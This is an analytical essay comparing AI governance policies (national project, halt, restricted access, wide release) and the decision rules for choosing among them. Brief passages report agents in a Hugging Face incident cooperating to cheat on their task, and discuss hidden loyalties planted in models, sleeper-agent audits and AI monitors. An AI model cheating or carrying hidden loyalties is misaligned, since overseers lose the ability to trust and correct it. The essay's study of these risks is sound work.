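A policy can make an AI takeover less likely and still do harm overall if it makes dictatorship or war more likely. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, describes this as a conflict between control and distribution in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He points out that concern about misuse or loss of control is a reason to restrict access to the strongest models and the research behind them, while concern about rule by a small group is a reason to widen it. He expects bad results from either extreme.

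The table compares four policies with business as usual. Under restricted access, only developers, governments and approved partners can use the strongest models. The direction of each effect is based on argument rather than measurement, and "disputed" means there are serious arguments for both directions.

| Policy | Loss of control to AI | Concentration of power | Misuse | War |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
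| Single national project | Disputed | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| International halt | Lower while it lasts, perhaps higher if it collapses | Disputed | Lower | Disputed |
| Restricted access | Disputed | Higher | Lower at first, disputed later | Disputed |
| Wide release | Higher | Lower | Higher, but disputed for cyberattacks | Disputed |

### One national project

The case for a single national project rests largely on security. Anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, so weak security at one company can undo the caution of all the others. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, a US research organisation, that developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models without government help. RAND defines five levels of security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) judged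 that as of September 2024 no company had reached even the third, which should keep out criminal gangs. A merged project would also end the race among American companies, because its managers could delay a model without losing customers to a competitor.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt both benefits. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Pooling all the West's chips might speed up the American project and widen its lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down once models became dangerous. But China might merge its own companies in response, or try to hold the project back by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competition could also slow the project down. And a government that had set up the project to beat China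 would find it politically hard to stop, however large its lead.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought therefore expects it to be better at keeping models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

A single project more clearly raises the risk of concentrated power. When several companies compete, each has the expertise and a reason to expose a rival's hidden loyalties, and each has to sell good models to stay in business. A monopoly removes those pressures and ties the only developer closely to the president. Congress could require the project to license its models to other companies and bar it from political spending, but a powerful enough project might ignore such rules. Forethought's *AGI and World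 Government* adds that if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI would determine what happened next for the whole world, including whether to give up its power.

Forethought's best guess is that centralization would be harmful overall because it concentrates power, though the researchers stress that they are very unsure. Their guess also depends on their judgements that regulators could restrain racing between companies and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10 per cent. Someone who puts that risk at 50 per cent could accept a much greater risk of dictatorship in return for a modest reduction in the risk from misalignment.

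Supporters of a single project can also reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Suppose four companies hold equally capable models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its model stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 34 per cent. A single project would be safer even if its greater value to spies doubled its chance of theft to 20 per cent. This argument fails if the government can protect several companies as well as it could protect one, which Forethought thinks it can.

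The design of a project may matter more than the number of projects. Forethought suggests that a central body could do only the initial training and safety testing, then let several companies adapt the models and sell access to them. Belfield would have the United States build frontier AI with its allies and private companies, which he thinks would be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely national effort. China would start outside this partnership, so it would have less reason to fear the project only if the later agreements Belfield proposes with adversaries came about. Hadshar prefers an international organisation that gives contracts to several competing developers, similar to Intelsat, which was set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a careless centralised project could damage national security more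 than the status quo would.

### Side effects of a halt

Scher and colleagues intend their draft agreement to reduce the risks of extinction, AI misuse and conflict between states. But enforcing a halt takes powers that no government or international body has today, such as the right to inspect every large data centre. Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse an "off switch" for AI to impose authoritarian rule. They think careful design and enforcement shared among several countries could limit this danger.

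The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* shows how far such powers might reach. It concerns Plan A, which slows AI down rather than halting it, but a halt that let people keep using existing models would involve monitoring many of the same data centres. Under Plan A, governments could physically tap those data centres and read what passed through them. According to the critique, AI services with a strict guarantee of keeping no records could use at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, while services without that guarantee could use the equivalent of up to 100 billion. Businesses, campaigners and politicians would all rely on AI by then, so a government that dropped the privacy rules could watch nearly everything they did.

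A Plan A co-author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that Kokotajlo wants a slowdown partly to avoid concentrating power. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that governments able to carry out Plan A could also carry out a version without the privacy rules and would have every reason to prefer it. He concluded that only a complete stop avoids the problem.

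Unlike a slowdown, a halt that keeps AI near its present level would prevent rulers from replacing soldiers and officials with machines. The inspectors would have new powers, but they would still be people who could refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Whether a halt concentrates power depends on whether those inspection powers are more dangerous than the AI it prevents.

Barak's objections to a pause are more practical. He considers extra time for safety research the best reason for a pause, but he doubts that society would use the time to adapt, since governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 but slowly to climate change. If a pause stopped new models but not sales, companies might compete even harder for customers before it ended. Countries might push their research up to the limit the agreement set. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers, as the Nuclear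 Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the states that had already tested a bomb. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Barak still wants governments to keep a pause as an option and to develop ways to verify one.

Countries that refused to join would also be a problem. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says a halt can work without them if the members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This argument is more convincing for a country that has to import its chips than for one that can make them. A halt also increases the reward for cheating, because a small secret project that would otherwise soon fall behind could take the lead if everyone else had stopped.

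If a halt collapsed, AI could advance very quickly. If countries kept building chips for permitted uses during a five-year halt, and the world's stock of chips doubled each year, developers would restart with 32 times as much computing power as when they stopped. Several years' worth of new abilities might then arrive within months, just after relations between governments had broken down. Limiting chip production would make the jump smaller, but people would also get less use out of existing AI. Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that any safety research done in those five years would survive the collapse, and that developers are already racing without a halt.

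The effect on the risk of war is uncertain for a similar reason. A halt that works removes the fear that a rival will suddenly pull ahead. But the draft agreement ultimately relies on disrupting forbidden projects, which could mean acting against a country with nuclear weapons.

### Restricting the strongest models

Restricting a dangerous model immediately makes it harder to misuse, but how long the benefit lasts is less clear. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier, so restrictions can delay misuse by only months. To delay it longer, a government would have to control downloadable models and even paid access to capable ones, and it would need new powers each time AI improved.

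They compare this with the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, so they imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption later made online banking possible. The example shows that governments can overestimate a technology's dangers. It is weaker evidence that they are overestimating the danger of a model that could help design a pathogen, since encryption mostly protects its users.

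Restrictions that keep a model from attackers for even a few months can help if somebody uses the time to build defences. Suppose a new model gives attackers a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and governments need 18 months to build defences that cut the yearly chance to 0.5 per cent. The chance of catastrophe during those 18 months is about 3 per cent if the model is public from the start, and about 2 per cent if restrictions keep it from attackers for the first six months. But if governments build no defences, the same restrictions lower the risk over ten years only from 18.3 to 17.5 per cent. Barak similarly sees refusals to answer questions about biological weapons as a way to gain time for better defences. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restrictions might help in the short run, but they fear that governments would rely on them and neglect the defences.

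Restricting who may build AI models can create new risks. When many services depend on one approved model, a single flaw exposes them all. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. It adds that if only a few companies may build such models, only their staff will have the access needed for some kinds of safety research.

Barak describes how restricted access might lead to war. In his story, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack that does serious but limited damage. The US government panics and withholds all new models from the public. Developers and security agencies keep using them, and rumours spread about what these models can do. China stops publishing its models and begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes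 first. Any of these steps could fail to happen, and Barak offers the story only as a rough outline. The most plausible part is how secrecy affects what each side believes about the other.

He also rejects the common view that a model too risky for the public may still be safe enough for its developer and the army. He argues that their uses are the most sensitive and that failures there are more likely to go unnoticed. The Hugging Face incident supports the second claim, since it mostly involved an internal model and OpenAI was slow to detect it. But the public includes people who want to cause harm, while a developer can vet its staff, so a model could be safe enough for internal use and still too dangerous to release.

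### Releasing them widely

Wide access to AI models gives journalists, courts, small companies and opposition parties some of the same abilities as the government. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* credits downloadable models with preventing concentration of power, but only alongside strong defences against misuse. Having the same model still does not make people equally powerful. A newspaper with ten chips can run a handful of copies, while a government with a million chips can run vastly more. Hadshar therefore also wants computing power spread more widely.

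Barak, like Narayanan and Kapoor, is not very worried about wide access to hacking skills. Automated tools have long found software flaws faster than people can, and defenders used them to fix the flaws because the tools were freely available. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, though attackers may adopt it sooner. Hospitals and small towns with no security staff would be most at risk in the meantime.

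Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Barak is unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing protections, such as controls on dangerous materials, would work equally well against attackers who use AI. Barnett and Scher are much more pessimistic because they think biological weapons are far easier to use than to defend against. They also point out that publishing models increases the number of groups able to do frontier research, which would make a later halt harder to organise. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour open models for now, as long as governments are ready to change course if superintelligence begins to look likely.

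Much of this disagreement is about downloadable models. A company that runs a model on its own computers and lets the public use it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Barak gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer thinking of using an American model. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but trying is much riskier if the model's owner might detect the plan. This deterrent disappears once the officer can download an equally good model.

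Monitoring users creates its own risk, because records of what everybody asks an AI would be very useful to an authoritarian government. Barak proposes that only AI monitors read the records, under strict rules about what they may report and how long anyone may keep the data. A government determined to abuse the system could change those rules, so the protection depends on the strength of the courts and legislature that enforce them.

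Wide release could lower or raise the risk of war. It reduces secrecy about what AI can do, but it also gives more states the means to build new weapons.

### Moving risk from one group to another

A measure can also shift the risk of a power grab from one group to another. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar worries that some safeguards do only this. Audits for hidden loyalties make it harder for a company's leaders to stage a coup, but they would also remove any loyalty that a well-meaning company had planted so that it could disable the government's AI if a president tried to seize power with it. Similarly, closer government supervision of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more power to abuse.

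Suppose a company's leaders and a head of state each have a 4 per cent chance of seizing power, and that only one of them can succeed. If audits cut the company's chance to 1 per cent but raise the head of state's to 6 per cent, the total risk falls from 8 to 7 per cent. An assessor who looked only at companies would conclude that the audits cut the risk by three percentage points, when they cut it by only one.

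In this case the shift may be small. A company that secretly controlled an army's AI would itself be a serious danger, so losing that check might matter little. A court with a publicly known power to shut the systems down could serve the same purpose. Hadshar's point applies more strongly to supervision, because officials who can stop a dangerous project may also be able to take it over.

People disagree about which group deserves more trust. Hadshar says that if people had to choose between the US government and Google as dictator of the world, some would prefer the government because its power has stronger checks, and others would prefer Google because they think it more competent. She compares the task to writing the US constitution, where each new power needed another to balance it. Tools can have the same problem, since software that helped millions of citizens organise against a coup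 could also help the plotters organise it.

### Measures that may lower several risks

Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency among the policies that make sense whichever forecast of AI is right. Outsiders can use the same disclosures to spot a misaligned model or a company abusing its power.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* takes the idea much further. It describes how Plan A's public research would work, which it calls "total research transparency". Anyone could read about frontier models and pay to run experiments on them. Outside experts could then check a developer's safety claims, and judges would have the evidence they need to enforce the rules. Sharing methods could also discourage some dangerous research. For example, a company would have little reason to develop models that reason in a form nobody can read if its competitors could copy them. Many researchers want models to keep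 reasoning in readable English because people can monitor it.

The main drawback is still that this would help secret projects. The plan guesses that about 67 per cent of progress in methods would leak under total transparency, 47 per cent if governments published edited reports instead, and 14 per cent if researchers had to live and work inside sealed sites. It calls these figures very rough and says they do not come from security experts. It still favours total transparency, because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

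The plan also has to keep the models themselves from leaking, so it would limit the data leaving each research site to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a thief who controlled the whole connection could still copy a one-terabyte model in about 12 days. The limit works only if somebody checks the public record of outgoing data and recognises the theft in time.

Some direct evidence indicates that outsiders learn too little under present arrangements. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher describes assessing four leading companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to misalignment, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they liked from the published report. For months only a few people at METR could see all the information.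 When the team could finally consult others, those people raised many points it had missed. This shows that limited access can hide relevant facts, but not how much full openness would reduce the risk. The researcher supports total transparency but accepts that it would destroy valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead, and expects governments to settle for outside auditors.

Greater openness would also make hidden loyalties harder to plant, because auditors could examine how a company trained its models as well as how the models behave. But the evidence that audits work comes mostly from simple test models, like the sleeper agents described earlier, so nobody knows how well audits would work against a skilled insider who had seen the tests.

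Giving legislatures and courts strong AI could help them keep up with an executive that uses it. Barak thinks they have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive. He would rather equip them with AI than train models to resist abuses of power on their own judgement. He thinks a model working on secret files cannot know enough about the world to judge, and he does not want AI deciding when to leak secrets. An AI inspector could read every document in an agency and report only what the law required. Officials could erase its memory afterwards, so they might let it see files they would never show a human inspector.

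An AI inspector would have to be independent of the systems it checked. Barak believes that today's models do not secretly work together towards goals of their own, so he trusts one model to monitor another. The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated to cheat, but they did so to complete their assigned task, not to pursue a hidden aim. The incident therefore does not refute Barak, but it is a reason to use inspectors from a different developer. No legislature has yet published a trial of such an inspector. A legislature could run a small test by planting irregularities in old records and comparing how many an AI and a human team found.

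Some defences avoid the conflict between control and distribution almost entirely. Companies that screen orders for genetic material can stop an attacker whether the attacker got help from a public, restricted or stolen model, and screening gives nobody control over AI. Barak supports screening, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, but it would do little to prevent a coup or a gradual loss of control.

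## Ranking policies by a stated goal

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about which policy is best, because they may want different things. The table gives invented probabilities of the five end states described earlier under each of three policies.

| Policy | Extinction | Permanent AI control | Permanent control by a small group | Recoverable catastrophe | None of these |
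| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light regulation | 8% | 6% | 4% | 12% | 70% |
| National project | 3% | 3% | 14% | 8% | 72% |
| International halt | 4% | 3% | 6% | 10% | 77% |

An assessor who cares only about extinction would choose the national project, which has the lowest risk at 3 per cent. Someone who wants to avoid every permanent loss would add up the first three columns (extinction, AI control and dictatorship) and choose the halt, at 13 per cent, compared with 18 for light regulation and 20, the highest total, for the national project.

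Extinction is only one percentage point less likely under this policy than under the halt, but permanent rule by a small group is eight points more likely. The halt is therefore better for anyone who considers such rule more than one-eighth as bad as extinction.

### Avoiding extinction and other permanent losses

The simplest reason to put preventing extinction first is that extinction would kill everyone alive. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers this reason enough and has come to see arguments about the distant future as an impractical detour.

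Others also count the people who would never be born. Bostrom once estimated that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations greatly overstate the benefit, partly because they ignore the other dangers humanity would still face. For example, if every later century carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries even if it avoided disaster from AI. At today's birth rate, about 130 billion people would be born in that time, far fewer than 10¹⁶.

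Bostrom also proposed a broader rule of thumb called "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Such catastrophes include permanent dictatorship and a future in which AI keeps humans alive much as people keep pandas. The rule works well if nearly every possible future is either very good or almost worthless, because then only the chance of reaching a good one matters.

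*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that futures are unlikely to divide so neatly. A permanent dictator might be cruel or kind, and a society that avoids catastrophe might still end up with poor values or institutions. In one of the paper's examples, governments can remove a 1 per cent chance of extinction by forming an authoritarian world government that makes all future life 5 per cent worse. Under Maxipok, they should form it, even though doing so lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95 per cent of what it could be. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about this argument, objects that proving better actions can exist does not show anyone how to find them.

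### Maximising expected welfare

To maximize expected welfare, an assessor has to assign a value to every outcome, including the good ones. Suppose extinction is worth 0, permanent AI control 0.1, permanent control by a small group 0.3 and a recoverable catastrophe 0.5. Suppose also that "None of these" is worth 1 under light regulation, 0.9 under the national project and 0.7 under the halt, because slower progress would delay AI's benefits. The halt then scores 3 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.5 + 77 × 0.7 = 61.0.

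| | Light regulation | National project | International halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected welfare, with a cost of delay | 77.8 | 73.3 | 61.0 |
| Expected welfare, with no cost of delay | 77.8 | 80.5 | 84.1 |

A large enough loss from delay reverses the whole ranking. The halt and light regulation tie when the outcome "none of these" is worth about 0.92 under the halt, so the halt ranks higher only if delay reduces the value of a good future by less than about 8 per cent.

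*Beyond Existential Risk* separates a policy's effect on the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from its effect on how good the future is if people avoid it. When the difference between the halt and light regulation is split this way, the halt scores 4.6 points higher because it makes permanent losses less likely, but 21.7 points lower because the futures without such a loss are worse on average. The small values given to AI control and dictatorship add another 0.3 points in the halt's favour. The assumed harm from delay is therefore a better place to start challenging the result than the risk estimates.

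### How much risk economic growth could justify

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raised economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter, γ (gamma). Every doubling of consumption adds the same welfare when γ is 1, but if γ is above 1, the welfare that consumption can bring has a ceiling.

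The table shows the highest acceptable risk in three cases.

| γ | Faster growth | Unlimited consumption at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones starts from evidence that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. If γ is 2, this implies that the average American already has six-sevenths of the welfare that unlimited consumption could provide. Even infinite wealth would then add too little to justify much risk. The same limit doesn't apply to gains from longer life. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which explains the much higher figures in the last column.

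If the halt in the invented example were permanent, light regulation would add four percentage points of extinction risk in return for AI's benefits. If we count only extinction and faster growth, that added risk would be barely acceptable with γ at 2 and too high with γ at 3, and evidence about AI cannot show which value is right.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent because future generations would also live longer. This result depends on treating a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that view would lower the acceptable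 risk.

*The AI Dilemma* also models only a choice between using AI and not using it, though people could wait until it was safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to examine whether a pause would be worthwhile. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had sometimes missed the best answer, and a pause was worthwhile under some assumptions after all.

### How long people alive today should wait

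In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive will otherwise eventually die. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy would rise from about 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

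Waiting can make the launch safer, but some people will die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best. Roughly, waiting is best as long as another year of safety work would lower the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year.

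If the risk today is 20 per cent, the best delay depends on how quickly safety work reduces it. If the work removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, waiting is not worthwhile. If it removes 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about eight months. At 50 per cent a year, the best delay rises to about two and a half years, because each year of waiting achieves more. At 90 per cent a year, 15 months is enough. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace.

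These short delays depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom converts the 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. But the 170,000 daily deaths he cites are only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the best delay in the eight-month example rises to nearly 11 years, or somewhat less if the calculation accounts for today's population ageing.

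The best delay also depends on whose interests count. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would have a reason not to wait only if something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. If that risk were 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay in the same example would be about 29 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) used this kind of comparison and found that a risk of a few per cent could be reasonable for humanity to take. People who valued only their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

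The same difference explains how much is lost through a halt in the invented table. Suppose 1 per cent of today's population died each year and missed almost all the benefits AI could have brought them. A delay of about eight years would then offset the 8 per cent difference between the halt and light regulation. But even a 20-year delay would be only 0.002 per cent of a million-year future, so someone who counted all those years equally would choose the halt.

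Bostrom tests several other assumptions. Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year usually lengthens the delay, because it makes the extra centuries of life less valuable. But it can shorten the delay if life after superintelligence would be far better, because discounting makes a later improvement worth less. Giving priority to the worse off tends to favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, and many have less time to wait. Someone who thinks life after about 70 has little value would wait longer, to protect the young, but Bostrom rejects this view for a world in which old people could be healthy again.

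He also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they could then study the system itself. In his models, pausing for months or a few years at that point often gives better results. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It requires that developers can study such a system safely, whereas Barnett wants governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

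Bostrom does not offer these calculations as a complete policy. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but says it might never get done. A reply to a critic in the discussion of the paper describes the interests of existing people as one "caucus" in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views each have some influence.

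In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally anyway. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that many people care about future generations, whose interests the paper leaves out. Surveys that offer people specific gambles could test his claim that most would refuse, though answers about such unfamiliar choices might be unstable.

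### Keeping risk below a tolerable limit

Another approach is to set a limit on risk that no policy may exceed, whatever its benefits. Nuclear regulators work partly this way. British guidance treats an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate from an industrial site, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

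All three invented policies would fail such a test. Even spread over 75 years, the national project's 3 per cent chance of extinction would be about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the British limit. Regulators also usually require large accidents to be much less likely than ones that kill a single person.

Häggström discusses setting a limit on the chance of extinction itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2 per cent. He accepts this risk because other dangers threaten humanity and AI might help to prevent them. Häggström does not give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at 10 per cent or more. He notes that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people still means 8,000 deaths on average, though he is wary of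 relying on such averages when probabilities are tiny.

A limit also has to specify what it covers. If each new model were allowed a 2 per cent risk of causing extinction, and the risks were independent, 35 releases at that limit would bring the total chance of extinction above 50 per cent. A limit for each company would have a similar problem. Governments would need one limit for all AI development over a stated period, and a way to divide it among developers.

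In the invented table, a 5 per cent limit on the risk of extinction would rule out light regulation, leaving the national project and the halt. An assessor could then choose the one with higher expected welfare, which would be the national project if delay does serious harm. A 15 per cent limit on the risk of any permanent loss would leave only the halt. But a 2 per cent limit on the risk of extinction would rule out every policy, and an assessor would still have to choose one, so a limit works best with a second rule, such as choosing the policy that comes closest to meeting it.

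Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. The public then doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, but if nobody can measure the risk well enough, the rule amounts to a halt. In that case, an assessor should treat it as a halt when comparing it with other policies, and account for the chance that the halt collapses.

### Consent and political legitimacy

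A policy might offer the best expected outcome and still be wrong because nobody asked the people it puts at risk. Häggström compares an AI company's chief executive to a taxi driver who wants to jump a gap in an opening bridge, though the driver at least asks the passengers first. Häggström also cites the Manhattan Project scientists, who tested the first atomic bomb after a few of them had investigated whether it might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, but the rest of the world had no say in the decision.

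In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring every person's informed consent, as doctors do with patients, cannot work for a technology that affects everyone, because a single person could veto it. He instead wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

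This standard can rule out a policy regardless of how likely catastrophe is under it. American voters could approve a national project, but they could not consent for the rest of the world. A treaty signed by most governments would come closer to worldwide consent, although many of those governments don't answer to voters. Children and future generations could not consent to either policy.

Requiring consent also favors the status quo. A dying patient whom a future AI might have cured has not agreed to a halt. Häggström can reply that people could lift a halt later but could not reverse extinction. That is a good reason to demand stronger consent for building superintelligence, but the patient's death would be irreversible too. A fair vote would therefore require telling voters about the likely harms of waiting as well as the risks of going ahead.

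### Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

So far, everyone in the example has accepted the same probabilities. But experts who agree that welfare is the right goal might still disagree about how hard it is to align AI. The next table gives new invented scores for expected welfare in each case.

| Policy | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
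| Light regulation | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| National project | 85 | 55 | 5 |
| International halt | 65 | 60 | 25 |

If both cases are equally likely, the national project has the highest average, at 70. If alignment has an 80 per cent chance of being easy, light regulation scores highest, with 80 against 79. An assessor who cannot justify either probability needs another way to choose.

The assessor could choose the policy with the best worst case. Light regulation could score as low as 40, the national project 55 and the halt 60, so the assessor would choose the halt. This rule protects against a disastrous mistake, but it ignores how likely the worst case is. Even if alignment had only a 1 per cent chance of being hard, the assessor would choose the halt, although light regulation would score about 90 on average and the halt about 65. The choice also depends on whose estimates the assessor takes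 seriously, since a single extreme forecast can determine the worst case.

Under the least-regret rule, a government compares each policy with the best choice in the same case and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Light regulation would score 20 points less than the halt if alignment proved hard, and the halt would score 25 points less than light regulation if alignment proved easy. The national project is never more than 5 points behind the best choice, so it ranks first. The rule suits a government that wants to avoid a large mistake in either direction.

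However, adding a policy that nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose someone proposes destroying most of the world's AI chips, which would score 30 if alignment were easy and 90 if it were hard. The largest regret would then be 50 for light regulation, 35 for the national project, 30 for the halt and 60 for destroying the chips. The assessor would now choose the halt over the national project, even though their scores haven't changed. Assessors using this rule should therefore agree on the list of serious policies before calculating the regrets.

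Governments can also put off the final choice while they try to learn more. The preparations that Barnett recommends, such as tracking chips, would keep a halt possible in the meantime. They would also help governments slow AI down or require particular safety methods, so they could be useful even without a halt.

Keeping the choice open is valuable only if better evidence arrives in time and governments act on it. Suppose the preparations lower the score by 2 points, and the two cases in the table are equally likely. If governments later learned for certain whether alignment was easy or hard, they could choose light regulation or the halt accordingly and average 75 points, or 73 after that deduction, compared with 70 for choosing the national project now. But if the evidence was right only 80 per cent of the time, they would average 68.5 after the deduction, and the preparations would not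 be worthwhile.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about safety tests. In his model, developers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer, launch it sooner if it keeps passing, and wait longer if it fails. Even these crude tests improve the expected result, but only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

Waiting can also close off choices. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, particularly if one international body controlled the timing. The people in charge might always have reasons to wait a little longer, and their successors could do the same. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another when they needed it. A government that wants to keep its options open therefore has to protect its ability to resume development as well as its ability to stop it, for example by having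 a pause end on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it.
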